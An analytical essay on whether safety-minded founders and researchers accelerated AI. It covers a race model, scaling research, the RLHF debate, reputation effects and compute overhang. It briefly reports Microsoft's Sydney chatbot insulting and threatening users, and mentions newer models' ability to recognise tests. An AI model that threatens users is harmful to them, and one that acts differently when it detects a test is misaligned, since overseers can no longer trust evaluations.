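Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* equally careful teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

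*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team lowers the level to 0.33 and raises the chance of disaster to 67%.

That result assumes the third team is no more careful than the others, but a worried founder promises to be more careful. The paper doesn't solve that case, but the same reasoning extends to it if the newcomer fixes its safety level in advance and the two incumbents then adjust theirs.

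| Third team | Incumbents' safety level | Newcomer's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | 50.0% |
| Same as the incumbents | 0.33 | 33% | 66.7% |
| Safety fixed at 0.75 | 0.44 | 11% | 52.2% |
| Safety fixed at 1 | 0.48 | 4% | 49.9% |
| Safety fixed at 1, with 0.5 added to its capability | 0.38 | 23% | 47.3% |

A careful newcomer does far less damage than an ordinary one, but it hardly ever helps. A slow one seldom wins, and a fast one frightens the incumbents into taking fewer precautions. The talented and perfectly safe newcomer in the last row would have cut the chance of disaster to 33% if the incumbents had stayed at 0.5, but their reaction cancels most of that reduction.

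More information usually makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows every other team's capability, the chance of disaster with µ and *e* at 1 is 67% for two teams and 75% for three. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance of their own chances. Labs today can test each other's products, so ignorance protects them less. More teams also mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats a large field. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

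Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and µ at 1, two teams who know nothing of anyone's capability take full precautions, but adding a third team raises the risk to 33%. People who leave a lab because they distrust its leaders, as Anthropic's founders did, probably have a high *e*, since they left partly to keep those leaders from winning. Anthropic's founders also split from an existing team to form a new one, while the paper's most practical advice is for teams to merge.

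The model doesn't include time, so it shows how competition makes AI more dangerous but not how much sooner AI arrives. It also assumes that safety can only lower a team's score. Dario Amodei disputes that assumption. He argues for a "race to the top", in which a careful company's success makes its rivals match its safeguards to keep customers, staff and the goodwill of lawmakers. He said in October 2026 that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

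Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, whose investigations of AI companies he says he admires. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the examples each man gave. Calvin cited a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy spending on AI that does AI research, and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business. He cited filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of Claude Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular.

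Amodei thinks his list far outweighs Calvin's, but the items can't be measured in a common unit. For example, a filter makes one kind of attack harder, while a chip team may make every later model arrive sooner. Mowshowitz accepts that the company made large sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. There is some evidence for the race to the top, since other labs copied Anthropic's safety framework. But they also copied its products, and copying a framework is much easier than following it when that means losing to competitors.

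### Scaling research and GPT-3

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model, its data and its computing power grow. By their main estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power lowered the error by about 11%. The pattern held over such a wide range that a lab could estimate how well a larger model would perform before paying for it. Four months later OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and could do many tasks from a few examples. Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both papers and then helped found Anthropic.

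This is probably the critics' best technical example. Spending ten times as much on a model was a gamble before 2020, but afterwards a company had a forecast to show its investors and a product that made the forecast believable. The forecasts also help safety researchers prepare for a model before it exists. OpenAI's recent proposal for a speed limit uses the same measure of error. But the forecasts help everyone who wants to build larger models, and those people had far more money than the safety researchers.

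The main reply is that other researchers were close behind. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design these models use, in 2017. A team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published similar scaling patterns for language, speech and images that same year. DeepMind trained a model larger than GPT-3 by the end of 2020 but kept the results private for a year.

The Baidu paper is the best evidence here that scaling research would have happened without OpenAI, because nobody at Baidu was copying OpenAI. But hardly anyone acted on the paper by building a giant model. DeepMind's model shows how fast a rival could follow, but DeepMind may have built it because of GPT-3's example. Google had the people, chips and data to go first but chose not to scale up aggressively, which suggests that it lacked the conviction of the people at OpenAI who expected AI to become dangerously powerful.

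### Training on human feedback

The best-documented dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Paul Christiano began working on the method there in 2017. Before then, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training a model on costly human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show it worked so that people would move on to its deeper problems, such as how to judge answers that no human can check.

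Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that RLHF mattered little to profits at that stage because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As models improved, RLHF would become more valuable, but it would also become more certain that others would develop it. He added that safety researchers are a small share of the field and don't try to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should be small.

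Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with him at length in the comments on the post. Habryka thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited at least half of that effect to human feedback. He also argued that no capabilities lab besides OpenAI and Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, had set up the method between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He took this as a sign that it wasn't about to appear anyway.

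Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He added that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good without him. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to a forceful argument against the work. If Habryka is right, a worried researcher can't justify such work by saying that another worried researcher would have done it anyway.

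Two of OpenAI's models allow a rough test of how much reinforcement learning helped. Text-davinci-002 was trained on answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, added reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. A reader who had tried conversing with both the older model and ChatGPT found ChatGPT clearly better. Another thought the excitement came mostly from ChatGPT's free and convenient chat window. OpenAI may also have changed the data between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

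A second test came in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot that called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka inferred that the next-best training method produced something too erratic to sell. That inference relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Still, a company's willingness to release a chatbot depends on its worst answers as well as its average ones, so human feedback may have done more to make ChatGPT fit for release than to make it more capable.

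Christiano later added a footnote guessing "wildly" that his work on human feedback and early language models made him one of the top 100 people speeding up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not one of the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also said in the discussion that the better argument against people like him was that they had helped train language models at all. Habryka thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step to ChatGPT had. The two disagreed about human feedback, but both of their arguments suggest that scaling did more to speed AI up.

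Christiano also acknowledged a mistake about the benefits. He had expected more ambitious safety methods, such as having two AIs debate while a person judges, to start working on fairly small models, but he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He thinks the most convincing criticism is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop human feedback and meanwhile worked on ideas suited to small models.

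From 2024, labs also began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. This training doesn't need human ratings, and researchers had used reinforcement learning in games long before, so Christiano's work can't explain all of it. But the teams that had built the tools for human feedback had a head start, and a full estimate of the effect of human feedback would include that advantage, whatever its size.

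### Attention

Anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity is also claiming that it will be able to do almost anything, and an ambitious listener may care more about the second claim. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. In the post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, Altman said that Yudkowsky got many of OpenAI's people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

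Altman was needling a harsh critic, so the superlative deserves some doubt, but the details are better supported. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Altman's own posts from 2015 show that he took the arguments about danger seriously before he proposed a lab. Yudkowsky never asked anyone to start DeepMind or OpenAI, but he couldn't control which part of his message people acted on.

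Warnings probably attracted the most money per listener when few people believed in powerful AI. In 2010, one convinced investor could decide whether DeepMind existed. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. Investors who knew that figure had little to learn about AI's potential from warnings of extinction. Worried people's warnings may therefore have done much to start the race but rather little to keep it going.

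Governments are harder to judge, because fear can lead them either to regulate AI or to race for it. Leo Szilard's warnings about a German bomb pushed the US to race for its own. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a similar comparison when he signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also describes how Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities pushed the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in controlling AI, to act as a gatekeeper for new models.

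In 2023, by contrast, Habryka feared that regulation would become much harder once Google and Microsoft were both committed to AI. A reader replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a run of alarming breakthroughs might turn the public in favour of regulation. Both predictions have come partly true. The companies spend far more than they did then, and their staff and leaders now ask Washington for help in slowing down.

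### A good name

A reputation for safety helps a lab hire people who would otherwise stay away. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, and then did capabilities research there. If he would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI, the reputation only moved him between labs. A safety reputation speeds AI up when it attracts someone who wouldn't have worked on frontier models, or keeps someone from leaving that work.

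Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs within the AI safety community, thinks career advisers make this worse. He complained privately to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, although some were in IT support, product management and general software engineering. 80,000 Hours described the jobs on its board as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. Ellen wrote that nine months after his complaint, it had removed one of the jobs he flagged and left the rest largely unchanged.

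Ellen argues that labs use their safety research to attract idealistic engineers and avoid stricter rules. One forum user asked whether he would prefer the labs to hire less worried people, and suggested that capabilities researchers would take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch with someone who was afraid of it. Ellen replied that he would rather the labs were openly reckless, so that the public could see what they were doing. But a lab with no safety team would be more dangerous in the meantime. Ellen agreed that safety staff could do good overall if some of them were prepared to expose bad practices.

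Anthropic's reputation probably helped it raise its early money, much of which came from people who shared its fears about AI, but reputation matters less now. Mowshowitz calculates from the company's prospectus that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. That much money comes from investors who want a return, and a rival with equally good models and no concern about extinction could raise it too. The early money may still have been decisive, because the company had to survive its first years to reach the later rounds.

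The claim that a reputation for safety wards off regulation now looks weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its views could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The company had reason to expect this after its dispute with the defence department over surveillance and weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court ruled in August 2026 that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but that in September a divided appeals panel upheld the department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

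A reputation for worrying about safety could still help a company shape the rules, because lawmakers may be more receptive to its draft bills. Calvin also criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden much of state law. Mowshowitz found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

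### Whether others would have arrived soon after

The most common defence of the worried founders is that Google and others would have built the same systems a little later. This defence is stronger for building the models than for releasing them. Google could have trained a model like GPT-3 whenever it wanted to, and it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021. But it didn't release LaMDA to the public, and it hurried out a rival product only after ChatGPT became famous. Without OpenAI, Google might have had similar models internally, with much less public excitement and far fewer companies trying to catch up.

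The defence is also weaker because worried people helped create several of the competitors it relies on, including DeepMind. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all began in the name of safety, and Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety and effective altruism, thinks they all greatly increased the danger.

Dickens adds several motives that might lead worried people to support fast progress without admitting it. Some own shares, and many enjoy machine-learning research and would have to give it up in a pause. A few have told him privately that they hope AI will let them live forever and will accept a risk to everyone else for that chance. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that he knows many colleagues whose main motive is to reduce the risk, and that people who only wanted enjoyable research could find it elsewhere. Both can be right, since a sincere belief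 may be easier to hold when it also serves the believer's interests.

The argument also depends on whether the labs could have agreed to slow down. In the discussion of Dickens's post, one participant guessed that Anthropic would have had about a 10% chance of reaching a meaningful agreement with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried, and suggested hiring professional negotiators to work only on that. Another put the chance at 1% or 2% and noted that such a deal might break competition law. Even a 10% chance would have justified a serious attempt if the danger is as great as the founders say. The labs' exchange of figures and proposals in late 2026 suggests that the lower guess was too pessimistic, though they have not yet agreed on anything binding.

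### Sooner but more gradually

Some worried insiders accept that they sped AI up and argue that this made it safer. Chips keep getting better and cheaper whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If labs hold back for years, unused computing power builds up (researchers call this an overhang), and whoever starts again can leap ahead. Altman used the idea in February 2023 to argue that the safest course was for powerful AI to arrive early and then improve slowly.

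Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fixed budget buys twice as much computing each year. A lab that trains a model every year doubles the computing each time, and its engineers can study each model before training the next. If the lab instead waited four years, its next model would use sixteen times as much computing as its last. If models become dangerous somewhere in that range, training every year gives the lab a good chance of seeing a milder version of the problem first.

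Christiano also argued that avoiding training on human feedback would have left the public underestimating AI for longer and reacting more abruptly when they found out. ChatGPT gave governments, journalists and safety researchers several years with systems too weak to do the worst damage. That time is a real benefit, and critics of the labs use it too.

The problem with the argument is that the supply of chips isn't fixed. ChatGPT's success led companies to order enormous numbers of them, and manufacturers built more capacity in response. Acceleration used up the old overhang, but it also led to far more computing power than would otherwise have existed. Dickens points out that OpenAI expressed concern about an overhang and then tried to expand the supply of hardware on a massive scale. A lab that believed its own overhang argument would have used existing chips and opposed a rush to make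 more.

The argument also depends on people using the extra warning. A gradual rise lets engineers study each model only if they have time between models, and competition shortens that time. One of Christiano's readers asked whether it would be even better if everyone then decided not to rush.

The claim that safety research needs strong models has a similar limit. Christiano's hundredfold error supports the claim, because some of the methods he cared about failed on the models he had. But a researcher who needs a strong model doesn't necessarily need the strongest one. Researchers could learn much from a model a year behind the frontier, and studying it wouldn't push anyone to go faster. They most need the newest model to study problems that appear only there, such as an ability, absent in earlier models, to recognise tests. Those problems would be less urgent if nobody had built that model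 yet.

### Counting the months

An estimate of how much someone sped AI up has to compare the actual date of some milestone with its date in a world where that person did something else. It needs a definite milestone, such as AI that can do AI research unaided, and a view of who would have done the work instead and when. For effects that work through money, it also needs to turn spending into speed. A simple version is

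time gained = β × *g* × *T*

where *g* is the proportional increase in spending, *T* is how long the increase lasts, and β is how strongly progress responds to money. If β is 1, then 10% more spending makes progress 10% faster. It is probably lower, because a field can't hire good researchers or build data centres instantly.

Habryka and Christiano started from almost the same estimate of the increase in AI investment. Habryka guessed that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, but thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by only one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly into AGI than most AI spending did, which made it three to five times as effective, and because he allowed for a small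 chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously.

Such gaps appear easily when the formula's inputs change. With a β of 0.4 and a 3% increase that lasts one year, the time gained is 0.6 weeks. If the money is four times as effective, the gain is 2.5 weeks, and if the increase also lasts four years, it is 10 weeks. None of these choices is unreasonable. If a rival would have launched a similar chatbot after six months, the increase lasts only half a year, and the gain is just over a week even with the more effective money.

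The dispute over numbers reflected a more general disagreement. Christiano thinks that technology depends mostly on fundamentals, such as the price of computing, while Habryka thinks that particular people and products matter more. Christiano first objected that if ChatGPT, GPT-3, Google's decisions and everything else each had such a large effect, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. He then corrected himself. When effects are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total variation, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each account for $10 billion. ChatGPT could therefore have had a large effect even if many other events did too.

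Company records may contain better evidence. Google's plans from 2022 would show whether and when it meant to release a chatbot, and the minutes of investment committees might show in how many decisions investors cited ChatGPT. Nobody has comparable evidence on the largest question, when powerful AI would arrive if worried people had never founded or funded a lab. Habryka thinks the AI safety community had quite a large effect on that date through its part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but is uncertain. Estimates that the date shifted by several months or by several years are equally defensible.

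Small individual effects can also add up to a large total. Christiano's own estimate is consistent with the figures behind it, since speeding up progress by 0.3% for three years gains about three days. But he placed himself among the top 100. If 30 of those people were worried about AI and each gained three days, together they brought it forward by three months, even though any one of them leaving would have made almost no difference. The people ranked above him presumably gained more than three days each.

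If AI development speeds up by a week, the harm depends on which week of safety research is lost. Christiano suggested that bringing a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week did little harm, because few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. That is right if the awakening itself draws people into safety research, because their work then also starts a week earlier and the lost week is an early one. But if the number of safety researchers grows at its own pace, through training programmes and donations, the world loses the last week before powerful AI arrives, when far more people would be working on the problem and would have the best models to study.
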